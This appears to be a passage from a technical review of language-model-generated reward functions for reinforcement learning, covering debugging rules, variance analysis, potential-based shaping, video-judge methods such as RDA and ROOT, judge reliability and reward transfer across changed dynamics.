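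The rules need careful calibration. In a test with three seeds, removing the reward-hacking rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, and the researchers suspect the rule had been raising false alarms. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but not yet to finish the task, can have a high reward and a low success rate, just like an agent that walks in circles. However, removing the rule about stalled learning lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that rule could not have fired. That 53-point drop must therefore be noise, so three seeds can establish little on this task.

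It makes sense to document the interface fully and warn the model about common mistakes before asking for any code. If the probe still fails, reasonable next steps are to show the model its code and results, or to try a second reward. The automatic warnings are the least proven part of the method.

### A bad reward or an unlucky training run

Rewriting a reward helps only if the reward is the problem. Let $J$ be a policy's final score and $f$ the generated reward function. The variation in scores then splits into two parts:

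$$\mathrm{Var}[J] = \mathrm{Var}_f\big[\mathbb{E}[J \mid f]\big] + \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}[J \mid f]\big]$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}_f[\mathbb{E}[J \mid f]]$ measures how much the average score differs from one reward to another. The rest of the variance comes from differences among policies trained on the same reward.

To estimate the two parts, the researchers first trained ten policies on one DoorKey-8×8 reward, and the policies' success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. When they used ten different rewards with the same training seed, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. The contrast depends on which reward and seed they held fixed, because a reward that nearly always works or nearly always fails will produce almost the same success rate in every training run.

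They therefore also trained every combination of five rewards and five training seeds, 25 policies per task. The estimated variance due to the reward is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{reward}} = \frac{MS_{\text{reward}} - MS_{\text{residual}}}{5}$$

where $MS_{\text{reward}}$ is five times the variance of the five rewards' average scores, and $MS_{\text{residual}}$ is the variation left over after accounting for both the reward and the seed. The same calculation, with rewards and seeds swapped, gives the share due to training seeds.

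| Task | Due to the reward | Due to the training seed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (a simple arm reaches a target) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes both noise and cases where a reward works with one seed but not another. On DoorKey-8×8, one training run usually shows whether a reward is good, and a bad reward will probably fail again on retraining. On Hopper, a search that trains each reward once may be ranking rewards mostly by luck. Only the DoorKey-8×8 figure is reasonably firm, with an interval of 66% to 100%. For Hopper, the reward's share could be anywhere from 0% to 63%.

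### False alarms in locomotion

The researchers then applied the loop to Hopper and to HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated runner. Both tasks already have dense rewards for moving forward, and neither has a point at which the agent succeeds, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero, while the mean reward was around 2,000. Both conditions for the reward-hacking warning therefore held in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful terms from its rewards.

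On HalfCheetah, the refined rewards led to an average return of 2,040, compared with 2,190 for one-shot rewards, which is well within the scatter. On Hopper, the refined rewards reached 525 and the environment's own reward reached 882, each with a total of 1,600 episodes. The refinement loop used 600 of its episodes on probes and then discarded the probe policies, so the robot would have gained more from longer training than from a new reward.

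To stop the false alarms, the researchers switched off the success-based rules and compared the return in the two halves of each probe. A fall of more than 10% triggered a warning about unstable learning, and a change of less than 5% triggered a warning about stagnation. They also wrote a new prompt with advice on speed and stability bonuses. The false alarms disappeared, but performance hardly changed, at 2,215 on HalfCheetah and 472 on Hopper.

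The debugging method is therefore domain-specific too. Its rules can fail even on a task with a clear success test, because the thresholds are set for positive bonuses on roughly the scale of MiniGrid's 1 point. The illustrative box-pushing reward gives only distance penalties until the box arrives. An agent that never moved the box would have a negative mean reward and no successes, so the system would warn of weak shaping however large the penalties were.

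Tasks with several agents can fail in ways that these rules do not cover. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) points out that misaligned incentives can make a team coordinate badly, especially when feedback about the task is sparse. For each new kind of task, someone has to work out how to recognize failure from the numbers, which itself takes expertise in rewards.

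### Preventing failures before training

Instead of diagnosing flooding afterwards, a designer can choose a form of reward in which bonuses cannot pile up. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* does this by splitting a task into stages. GPT-4o lists the stages, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and writes code that works out the current stage from the state. It also writes a function $\Phi(s)$ for overall progress, normally the number of completed stages plus a fraction for the current one. The reward is then

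$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \text{bonus on success}$$

This is potential-based shaping, and the progress terms largely cancel when added up over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In potential-based shaping, the total shaping reward depends only on the start and end of the path, so an agent gains nothing by walking in circles. A badly chosen potential function $\Phi$ can still make the best policy harder to learn. The shaping formula contains the discount factor, so the reward has to change whenever the discount factor does.

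The researchers tested the method on simulated robot arms with five seeds per task. On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while the comparison methods, including Text2Reward, stayed below 15%. The policy also received a description of its current stage, which sped up learning, but the method did better than Text2Reward even without that description.

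Another comparison used the progress value as the reward at every step. The reward per episode kept rising during training, while the success rate rose and then fell. This looks very much like flooding, since an agent can collect a high progress value at every step without finishing the task.

The method doesn't stop the model from misreading variables. The published example code for picking up and placing an object should measure progress towards the object by comparing the gripper's current distance from it with the starting distance. The code uses the current gripper position for both, so progress stays at zero until the object moves. At the last stage, the code sets total progress to 1, although it was close to 3 just before. The agent therefore receives a negative shaping reward for reaching the goal, and the success bonus has to outweigh that penalty.

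Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tries to find doubtful reward terms before combining them. A language model writes several versions of each term, for example for speed or stability. The system compares their text, and also their meaning as CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, represents it. Each term $R_i$ then gets an uncertainty score:

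$$U(R_i) = 1 - \max\big(S_{\text{text}}(R_i),\, S_{\text{semantic}}(R_i)\big)$$

If the versions are dissimilar on both measures, the score is high and the model writes alternatives. The system then tunes each term separately with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose promising settings to try next. Finally, it recombines the terms.

On the 20 two-handed tasks from EUREKA's tests, the method succeeded 65.6% of the time on average, compared with 55.3% for EUREKA and 45.9% for the human rewards. On the nine Isaac Gym tasks, its average normalised score was 5.62, compared with 2.66 for EUREKA. An average above 3 must be uncapped, so a single task with a weak human reward could account for much of the 5.62. The two-handed result is easier to interpret, although Mo does not name the language model.

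Tuning the terms separately raised success on the two-handed tasks by 8.7% compared with tuning the whole reward at once. The uncertainty scores mainly saved time, since training needed 20% fewer iterations to reach the same performance.

The uncertainty score measures agreement between the versions, not correctness. If the model wrongly treats action 0 as "go up", every version may contain the same mistake and the score will be close to zero. Separate tuning can also miss flooding, because whether a bonus is too large depends on the other terms. A short probe of the combined reward is still the simplest way to catch both problems.

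## Checking whether the trained policy follows the instruction

A policy can complete a task nearly every time without following all of its instruction. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a goal. A humanoid trained with a reward from EUREKA got the package to the goal in 95% of rollouts, but did so by throwing or kicking it.

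*Instruction alignment* is how well a policy's behaviour meets all of the instruction's requirements, not only the end state. A policy that delivers a package by throwing it counts as successful but is poorly aligned.

### Why the numbers miss a thrown package

The success test for this task passes, and the episode ends at once, when the horizontal distance between the package and the goal is less than 10 cm. The test ignores the package's height and speed and the position of the humanoid's hands, so a package flying over the goal would pass. The package is an 80 cm cube that weighs only about 2.6 kg, so it is probably fairly easy to throw.

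EUREKA's summary of the training run doesn't show the problem either, because a term for the package's distance from the goal improves whether the humanoid pushes the package or throws it. If the reward has no term for contact, nothing in the summary distinguishes pushing from throwing. Even with such a term, a low average could come from a light touch throughout or from a firm grip just before a throw, and someone has to look at individual rollouts to tell which happened.

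### How the Reward Design Agent uses video

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) gives that job to a vision-language model. It searches over reward code as EUREKA does, but replaces the task metric with a score for how well the policy's behaviour matches the instruction. The search goes through these steps:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the environment code and a picture of the scene, and splits the task into subtasks. For the package it wrote seven, including standing upright, getting behind the package and placing both hands on its rear face.
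2. GPT-5 writes four candidate rewards for a tabletop task, or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum of terms that correspond to the subtasks.
3. The system trains a policy on each candidate. To save time, training can continue from the best policy of the previous round.
4. The system records three rollouts of each policy. GPT-5 looks at images from each rollout together with the values of the reward terms. It describes what the robot does in each subtask and scores the subtask 0, 0.5 or 1.
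5. The system averages these scores over subtasks and rollouts, keeps the candidate with the highest average and summarises its recurring failures.
6. GPT-5 rewrites the subtask that contributed most to the unwanted behaviour, if any needs it, and then revises the reward code. The search runs for five rounds.

In one round of the package task, the humanoid crouched and pushed the package by leaning its upper body against it. GPT-5 scored the subtask about hands 0.5, and pointed out that the hand-contact term was only 0.14 to 0.25 early in the push. It rewrote the subtask to require both palms on the rear face throughout. It also changed the code so that moving the package pays only in proportion to the contact of the weaker hand. In simplified form:

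```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
push_reward = forward_speed_reward * both_hands
progress_reward = closeness_to_goal * both_hands
```

These terms now give almost no reward for a package in flight, because it is out of reach of the hands. The code still only estimates contact, using the distance between each hand and the centre of the rear face, so a hand hovering at the centre scores higher than one pressing firmly 20 cm to the side, which gets less than 0.4.

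The policy for this task reached 100% success after two rounds, when its alignment score was only about 0.30. Later rounds raised the score to 0.68. Stopping the search at 100% success would have kept a policy that made the humanoid lean.

### Success and alignment on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids. EUREKA also used GPT-5, with the same instructions and amount of training. To measure alignment, they used GPT-4.1 to rate, from videos, how well the final policies followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

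| Average over tasks | Human sparse reward | Human dense reward | EUREKA | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, success | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| ManiSkill, alignment | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| HumanoidBench, success | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench, alignment | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The alignment comparison is a little unfair to the human-designed rewards for the humanoid, because the people who designed them had never seen the instructions. HumanoidBench comes without written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves.

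RDA matched EUREKA's success rate on seven tasks and had a lower one on five. The table shows those five and three others where the two systems differ in an interesting way.

| Task | Success, EUREKA | Success, RDA | Alignment, EUREKA | Alignment, RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Insert a peg from the side | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Roll a ball | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
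| Humanoid: push an object | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid: basketball | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Plug in a charger | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid: package | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Humanoid: open a door and leave | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

RDA's small lead in ManiSkill success comes entirely from the charger task. On the other 11 tasks, EUREKA averages 0.95 and RDA 0.92. Each task had three random seeds, so a success rate of 0.67 probably means one of the three runs failed. Several of these differences may each reflect a single run.

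The basketball result casts doubt on the alignment scores. RDA's policy never scored a basket, yet GPT-4.1 gave it full marks, although its instructions reserve the top rating for rollouts that achieve every goal. Lee and colleagues report that rewards for catching the ball had discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it. Without basketball, RDA's average alignment on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.60, against 0.46 for EUREKA. The remaining lead comes from two tasks, since EUREKA scored higher on the door task.

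The evidence that video helps is stronger for the charger and package tasks. In an ablation study on these two tasks, Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to EUREKA one at a time. Continuing from earlier policies raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.35, and adding video analysis raised it to 0.82. Video analysis also raised success from 0.55 to 0.83.

The benefit of splitting the task into subtasks is uncertain. It appeared to raise success from 0.83 to 1.00, but the full system's success rates in the main results average only 0.83 on these two tasks. A whole search took 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

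### ROOT's record of past experiments

RDA revises only the best reward of the latest round. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) keeps every experiment in a tree, as RF-Agent does, and adds a description of what the robot did. Each entry contains the reward code, the trained policy, the planned change, the training statistics, the video observations and a short lesson from the result. Rewards that crashed stay in the tree too.

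After a few initial attempts, each round has three stages. In the reasoning stage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes three roles:

- The *proposer* reads the tree and suggests an earlier reward to return to and a change to try. If several changes to the same reward have brought no progress, it has to look elsewhere.
- The *critic* checks the proposal against past experiments. Its prompt requires it to name at least one experiment that the proposer overlooked and at least one weakness in the plan.
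- After a limited number of exchanges, the *strategist* chooses the starting reward and writes exact instructions, including formulas and ranges for the weights. These have to be complete because the model that writes the code does not see the debate.

PPO then trains a policy from scratch. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses views from several camera angles to describe how the policy's movement differs from the request. At the end of the search, ROOT compares these descriptions and returns the policy that seems to match the request best. ROOT uses a language model to choose where to search next based on the evidence, whereas RF-Agent uses a formula based on scores.

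During the search, the proposer's prompt instructs it to trust measurements over the video judge's description when the two conflict. For example, if the description says that a robot is walking but its measured speed is zero, the proposer should rely on the speed.

### One method, very different gaits

The test covered seven movements by four simulated robots. The Go2 is a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, and the ant is a simpler four-legged body. Diagonally opposite legs move together in a trot, while legs on the same side move together in a pace. A canter is an asymmetric gait with three beats. The hopper and the cheetah only had to move forward as fast as possible.

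The comparison included EUREKA, Text2Reward, Language to Rewards and two methods this report has not yet described, CARD and LAPP. CARD also revises reward code, and it evaluates the code using preferences between rollouts. LAPP trains a reward model on a language model's preferences between rollouts. All five methods used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they used different numbers of candidates.

Three models, Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V, rated posture and leg coordination from 1 to 5 to produce the alignment score. "Best other" in the table is the highest score among the four remaining methods.

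| Movement and measure | EUREKA | Best other | ROOT | Alignment, EUREKA | Alignment, best other | Alignment, ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 trot, accuracy | 79.6% | 79.5% (CARD) | 86.8% | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Go2 pace, accuracy | 74.9% | 77.5% (Text2Reward) | 78.4% | 4.56 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Go2 canter, accuracy | 0.8% | 70.8% (LAPP) | 70.5% | 2.78 | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| Ant crab-crawl, accuracy | 1.8% | 65.2% (Text2Reward) | 47.7% | 2.56 | 3.67 | 4.44 |
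| Ant spider-creep, accuracy | 1.0% | 54.4% (LAPP) | 35.5% | 2.06 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Hopper, speed × survival | 0.19 | 1.71 (CARD) | 1.82 | 1.39 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Cheetah, speed × survival | 1.79 | 7.08 (Text2Reward) | 6.99 | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

"Accuracy" means something different for different gaits, so EUREKA's 79.6% and 0.8% are not two points on one scale. For trot and pace it is a product of four scores, for survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness:

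$$A = 100 \times S \times V \times C \times M$$

A robot that scores 0.95 on all four gets 81%, and a zero on any one makes the result zero. For canter, accuracy is the share of detected gait cycles with the right three-beat pattern, multiplied by survival. For the ant, accuracy measures whether the right legs touch the ground together while the robot is moving.

EUREKA's canter was still a real failure, because two other baselines and ROOT each had at least one method above 67% on the same measure. Its policies for the ant did no better. Testing EUREKA only on trotting and pacing would have given no reason to expect these failures.

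Other methods' accuracy varied just as much between gaits. LAPP had the highest accuracy on canter and spider-creep but scored zero on trot. Language to Rewards scored 35.0% on spider-creep and 9.8% on trot.

Trot and pace may have been easier partly because people specified some of the reward terms. ROOT's prompt for these two gaits requires terms for the timing of foot contacts and the height of the body. The trot and pace policies also trained for about 98 million steps, compared with 30 million for canter and 20 million for the ant.

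ROOT came second on accuracy or speed for canter, crab-crawl, spider-creep and the cheetah, and scored slightly below EUREKA on alignment for pace. It had the highest alignment score without a tie on only two movements, canter and crab-crawl. Its advantage is consistency, since it was the only method tested that did not fail badly on any movement.

Both the record of past experiments and the video judge seem to contribute to accuracy. On crab-crawl, spider-creep and canter, average accuracy fell from 51.2% to 10.7% when Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the record, and to 1.9% when they removed the video judge as well. They did not test removing only the video judge. The paper's error ranges describe repeated rollouts of one selected policy, so they do not show how much a second search would differ.

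### How much the judges can establish

A search that keeps whichever reward its judge likes best will also tend to select the judge's mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this for language-model judges. If a judge's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average overestimate for the best-looking of $K$ candidates is at most

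$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

apart from any constant bias. For the 40 candidates in one of RDA's humanoid searches, this is about $2.7\sigma$. Afrin and Shihab also prove that agreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. Detecting it requires an outside measure.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings so that GPT-5 would not grade its own search. This helps, but both models come from the same company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company, and also higher between more accurate models. Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. ROOT's three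 final judges are separate from Gemini, but one of them, Gemma, also comes from Google.

Judges also make many mistakes. In 78 of 100 clips in *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on video models for robotics, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on whether a real robot had succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and Gemma 4 31B, one of ROOT's judges, scored 0.75.

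The models were good at detecting which object had moved but poor at detecting whether two things were touching. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. They also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. This matters for the package, where the main question is whether the hands stay on it. *RoboTrustBench* (2026), which used AI-generated robot videos, likewise found model judges useful for assessing task completion but unable to replace people in assessing fine visual detail.

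Text shown with the images can also change a judge's verdict. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested three models on clips of robots losing progress. Adding a single false statement that the robot was making progress overturned many correct verdicts. RDA's judge receives reward values during the search, and ROOT's final judges receive simulator facts about falls. Such text can correct a visual mistake if it is accurate, but the verdict is then not based on the images alone.

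ROOT's results show that ratings can differ widely from measurements. The judges gave Language to Rewards 4.61 for its trot, almost the same as ROOT's 4.67, although its measured accuracy was 9.8% and ROOT's was 86.8%. They gave LAPP 3.94 for a trot with an accuracy of zero. The product formula exaggerates such gaps, but Sadikoglu and colleagues agree that the ratings alone cannot show that the coordination is correct.

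People also compared videos from ROOT and the baselines for crab-crawl, spider-creep and canter, without knowing which method had produced each video. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the movement. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

The paper does not give the number of raters or comparisons. About 60 independent comparisons would distinguish 63% from chance, but distinguishing 51% would take nearly 10,000. The baselines in this test also included policies with accuracies near 1%, so a larger preference for ROOT might have been expected. The human results support a modest improvement, but for at least one movement they are consistent with no improvement.

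| Check | RDA | ROOT |
|---|---|---|
| Measure computed from the simulator | The benchmark's success test, which ignores how the robot did the task | Speed, survival and foot contacts, with a different formula for some gaits |
| Judge separate from the search | GPT-4.1, from the same company as GPT-5 | Three models, one from the same company as Gemini |
| Human ratings | None | Preferences on three of seven movements |
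| Repetition | Three random seeds per task | Three evaluation seeds of one selected policy |

ROOT has better independent checks, and Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran its trotting policy on a physical Go2. RDA shows more clearly why alignment must be measured separately, but the size of its improvement depends on a single model's ratings.

### A checking procedure

Someone with a newly trained policy can combine these methods without relying on any one of them. For the package, the procedure could look like this:

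1. List the requirements before training. The humanoid should walk to the package, stand behind it, keep both hands on it and push it along the floor to the goal. A model can draft the list, but the person who wants the task done should read it, because nobody will check a requirement that is missing.
2. Run the task metric on new rollouts, and add a simple measure for each requirement that the simulator can express. The centre of the package is 0.4 m above the floor when it is at rest, so a check on its height would catch most throws. Measuring how long both hands stay near the package would catch kicks. It is best to keep these measures out of the search, so that they remain an independent test.
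3. Watch videos of randomly chosen rollouts, including some that failed. A model can screen many more, one requirement at a time, preferably without seeing the reward values. Close-ups help a little where contact matters: cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best model's balanced accuracy in FailBench by about two percentage points.
4. Ask people to judge a random sample without telling them which reward produced it, and compare their verdicts with the model's. The comparison should treat good and bad rollouts separately, since a judge that always says "success" looks accurate when most rollouts are good.

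People need to check a reasonably large sample of rollouts. If they find no violations in $n$ independent rollouts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Thirty clean rollouts are therefore compatible with a policy that throws one package in ten. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real trials.

The same sample can test the reward itself. If people also rank the rollouts, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from Muslimani and colleagues measures how closely the reward's ranking matches theirs. A reward that gives a quick throw a higher return than a slow, careful push needs revision even if every package arrives.

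## Why a reward can stop working when the environment changes

A policy that passes all of these checks has passed them in only one environment. The illustrative box-pushing reward worked in its first simulator, and much of what could go wrong elsewhere is visible in its three terms:

```python
approach = -0.1 * distance(gripper, box)
progress = -1.0 * distance(box, mark)
arrival = 10.0 if distance(box, mark) < 0.05 else 0.0
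```

| Assumption in the code | A change that breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variables for a gripper, a box and a mark | A four-legged robot with no gripper | The code crashes |
| Distances in metres | A simulator that uses centimetres | Distance penalties grow a hundredfold, and the bonus requires accuracy of half a millimetre |
| A workspace the size of a table | A warehouse, with the mark 30 m away | The penalty starts at 30 per step and dwarfs the bonus |
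| 5 cm is close enough | A slot that the box must fit to within 1 cm | A box that misses the slot earns the full bonus |
| Weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 | A long detour to get behind the box | The detour may cost more than arriving is worth |
| A clear straight line to the mark | A low wall in the way | The progress term favours pressing the box against the wall |

ManiSkill's version of the task also uses a 1 cm contact threshold, so a bulkier gripper that can't get that close to the point behind the cube would earn no reward for pushing. Of all these changes, only the missing gripper causes an error message. With the others, the code still runs and training continues with a reward that no longer fits the environment.

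The wall can cause two failures, depending on the discount factor. Suppose it stops the box 20 cm from the mark, and moving the box around it takes 40 steps, at an average distance of 50 cm from the mark. If we ignore the small approach term, then at a discount factor of 0.98, pressing the box against the wall forever gives a discounted return of −10, and going around gives about 209. The best policy still delivers the box, but an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps may never find it, because moving away from the wall lowers the reward at first. At a discount factor of 0.8, pressing gives −1 and going around gives −2.5, so the best policy is to leave the box at the wall.

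Most of the theory on this subject is about whether the best policy changes, and much less is about whether an algorithm will find that policy.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which intermediate rewards are safe to add. Their answer is potential-based shaping, which the Progress Reward Model uses to stop bonuses from piling up. The term for each step is

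$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the potential $\Phi(s)$ could be minus the distance from the box to the mark, and $s'$ is the state that actually follows $s$. After discounting, the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from each step cancels with the $-\Phi(s)$ from the next, so only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains after $T$ steps. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore lowers the return by $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Since the agent doesn't choose its starting state, every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

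This argument does not use the dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that the result holds for any dynamics and any distribution of starting states.

An inaccurate potential can't change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let a vision-language model guide the potential, even though the model's judgements may be mistaken. But with the wall in place, a potential based on straight-line distance still misleads the agent in the same way as the original progress term.

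Tasks that end need one more condition, which Grześ analysed: the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ stays in the return, and the agent can profit from ending the episode in the wrong place. Say the potential is $10(1-d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from box to mark. The episode ends when the box reaches the mark, which pays 1, or falls off the table 10 cm from the mark, which pays nothing. Leaving out $\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same in both cases, the returns at a discount factor of 0.98 are:

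| Outcome | Potential kept at the end | Potential set to zero at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Box reaches the mark after 60 steps | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Box falls off after 10 steps | 7.4 | 0 |

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the final state to subtract its potential. Setting the final state's potential to zero solves this, but it gives the last step a large negative shaping reward, which looks like a penalty for finishing.

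When only reaching the goal is rewarded, setting the final potential to zero gives the same return to all episodes that start in the same place and miss the goal, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps the final potentials, giving up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

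Ordinary bonuses don't cancel in this way. The progress term in the box-pushing code applies a penalty for distance at every step, so its total depends on the whole route and how long it takes. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an early experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it received a bonus for progress towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. A potential-based reward would have penalised the half of each circle that led away from the goal.

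When the dynamics are unknown, potential-based terms are the only additions to a reward that are safe for every task. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) states that for any other added term, there is some task reward and some dynamics for which none of the original best policies remains best. Other bonuses aren't always harmful in practice, and *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that robotics has mostly kept using them.

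### How old dynamics get into a reward

A reward can work perfectly in one environment because it encodes what the actions do there. For example, a robot in state S can take action *a*, which leads to a good state A, or action *b*, which leads to a bad state B. Both states lead back to S. One designer rewards the state reached, giving +1 for A and −1 for B, and another rewards the action, giving +1 for *a* and −1 for *b*. The environment then changes so that *a* leads to B and *b* leads to A.

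| Reward | Best action before the swap | Best action after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| On the state reached | *a*, which leads to A | *b*, which leads to A |
| On the action | *a*, which leads to A | *a*, which leads to B |

Before the swap, no amount of testing could separate the two rewards, because they give the same number at every step.

Fu and colleagues use a version of this example, and show that the action reward can come from perfectly valid potential-based shaping. Let the true reward be +1 on leaving A and −1 on leaving B, with no discounting, and set $\Phi(S)=0$, $\Phi(A)=1$ and $\Phi(B)=-1$. The shaping adds 1 to action *a* and cancels the reward for leaving A, and does the reverse for B. If someone then stores the result as a table of states and actions, the old dynamics are inside it:

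```python
bonus = gamma * potential(next_state) - potential(state)  # still right after the swap
bonus = 1.0 if action == "a" else -1.0                    # wrong after the swap
```

The first line uses the state the robot actually reached. After the swap, action *a* leads to B, so the line correctly returns −1. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) makes the general point that shaping preserves the best policy only if the next state in the formula is the one the environment produces.

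Reward code can have this fault without mentioning an action, as ManiSkill's fixed approach point behind the cube shows.

### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is especially exposed to this problem. A demonstration shows what the expert did, and a reward for *a* explains the choice of *a* just as well as a reward for reaching A. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward $r'$ *disentangled* from a set of dynamics $\mathcal{T}$ if it has the same best policy as the true reward $r$ under all of them:

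$$\pi^*_{r',T} = \pi^*_{r,T} \quad \text{for every } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two things in turn. A *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator takes for the expert's. An unrestricted discriminator ends up scoring each action by how good it was in the old environment, which is the fault in the two-action example. AIRL therefore builds the discriminator around the sum

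$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are both learned. The $h$ terms can absorb any shaping, and $g$ sees only the current state, so it can't reward an action directly. After training, $g$ is the reward to reuse.

Fu and colleagues tested this in three settings. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal after the dynamics changed. A version that also took actions as input did only slightly better than random behaviour. In a maze, they moved the wall to block the old route, and the state-only version was the only method that reached the goal consistently.

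Finally, they disabled and shrank two legs of a four-legged "ant" that had to move forward. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy, true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy, state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| New policy, state-only reward from an earlier method (GAN-GCL) | −43.4 |
| Old policy that imitated the expert (GAIL), reused | −58.8 |

The ant trained with the AIRL reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration had shown. The reward transferred successfully, though training on the true reward gave a score more than twice as high. A reward that ignores actions can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

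Later results for AIRL were worse. Gleave and colleagues ran it on the same maze task, where policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2 in the original maze and −6.6 after the wall moved. New policies trained on the state-only AIRL reward scored −27.3 and −22.7, although the policy trained alongside that reward had scored −5.4 in the original maze, close to the best possible. Because the reward failed to train new policies well even in the original maze, the change in dynamics can't be the main cause of the failure.

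Luo and colleagues argue convincingly that the discriminator may lose its ability to evaluate an untrained policy, because by the end of training it has long been comparing the expert with a policy that is nearly as good. A new policy starts out untrained, so the first rewards it receives can be wrong. Fu and colleagues mixed in samples from the previous 20 rounds to reduce this problem. Luo and colleagues go further by keeping a collection of past discriminators. They also let the reward depend on actions, but train its inputs to contain as little information as possible about the next state.

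### What the state-only theorem covers

Fu and colleagues give two theorems. The theorem that supports their method makes these assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the state.
- The learned reward leads to the same best behaviour as the true one in the training environment. More exactly, the values of all actions in a state differ by the same amount under the two rewards.
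- The states are all linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains.

The conclusion is that the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it has the same best policy under all dynamics.

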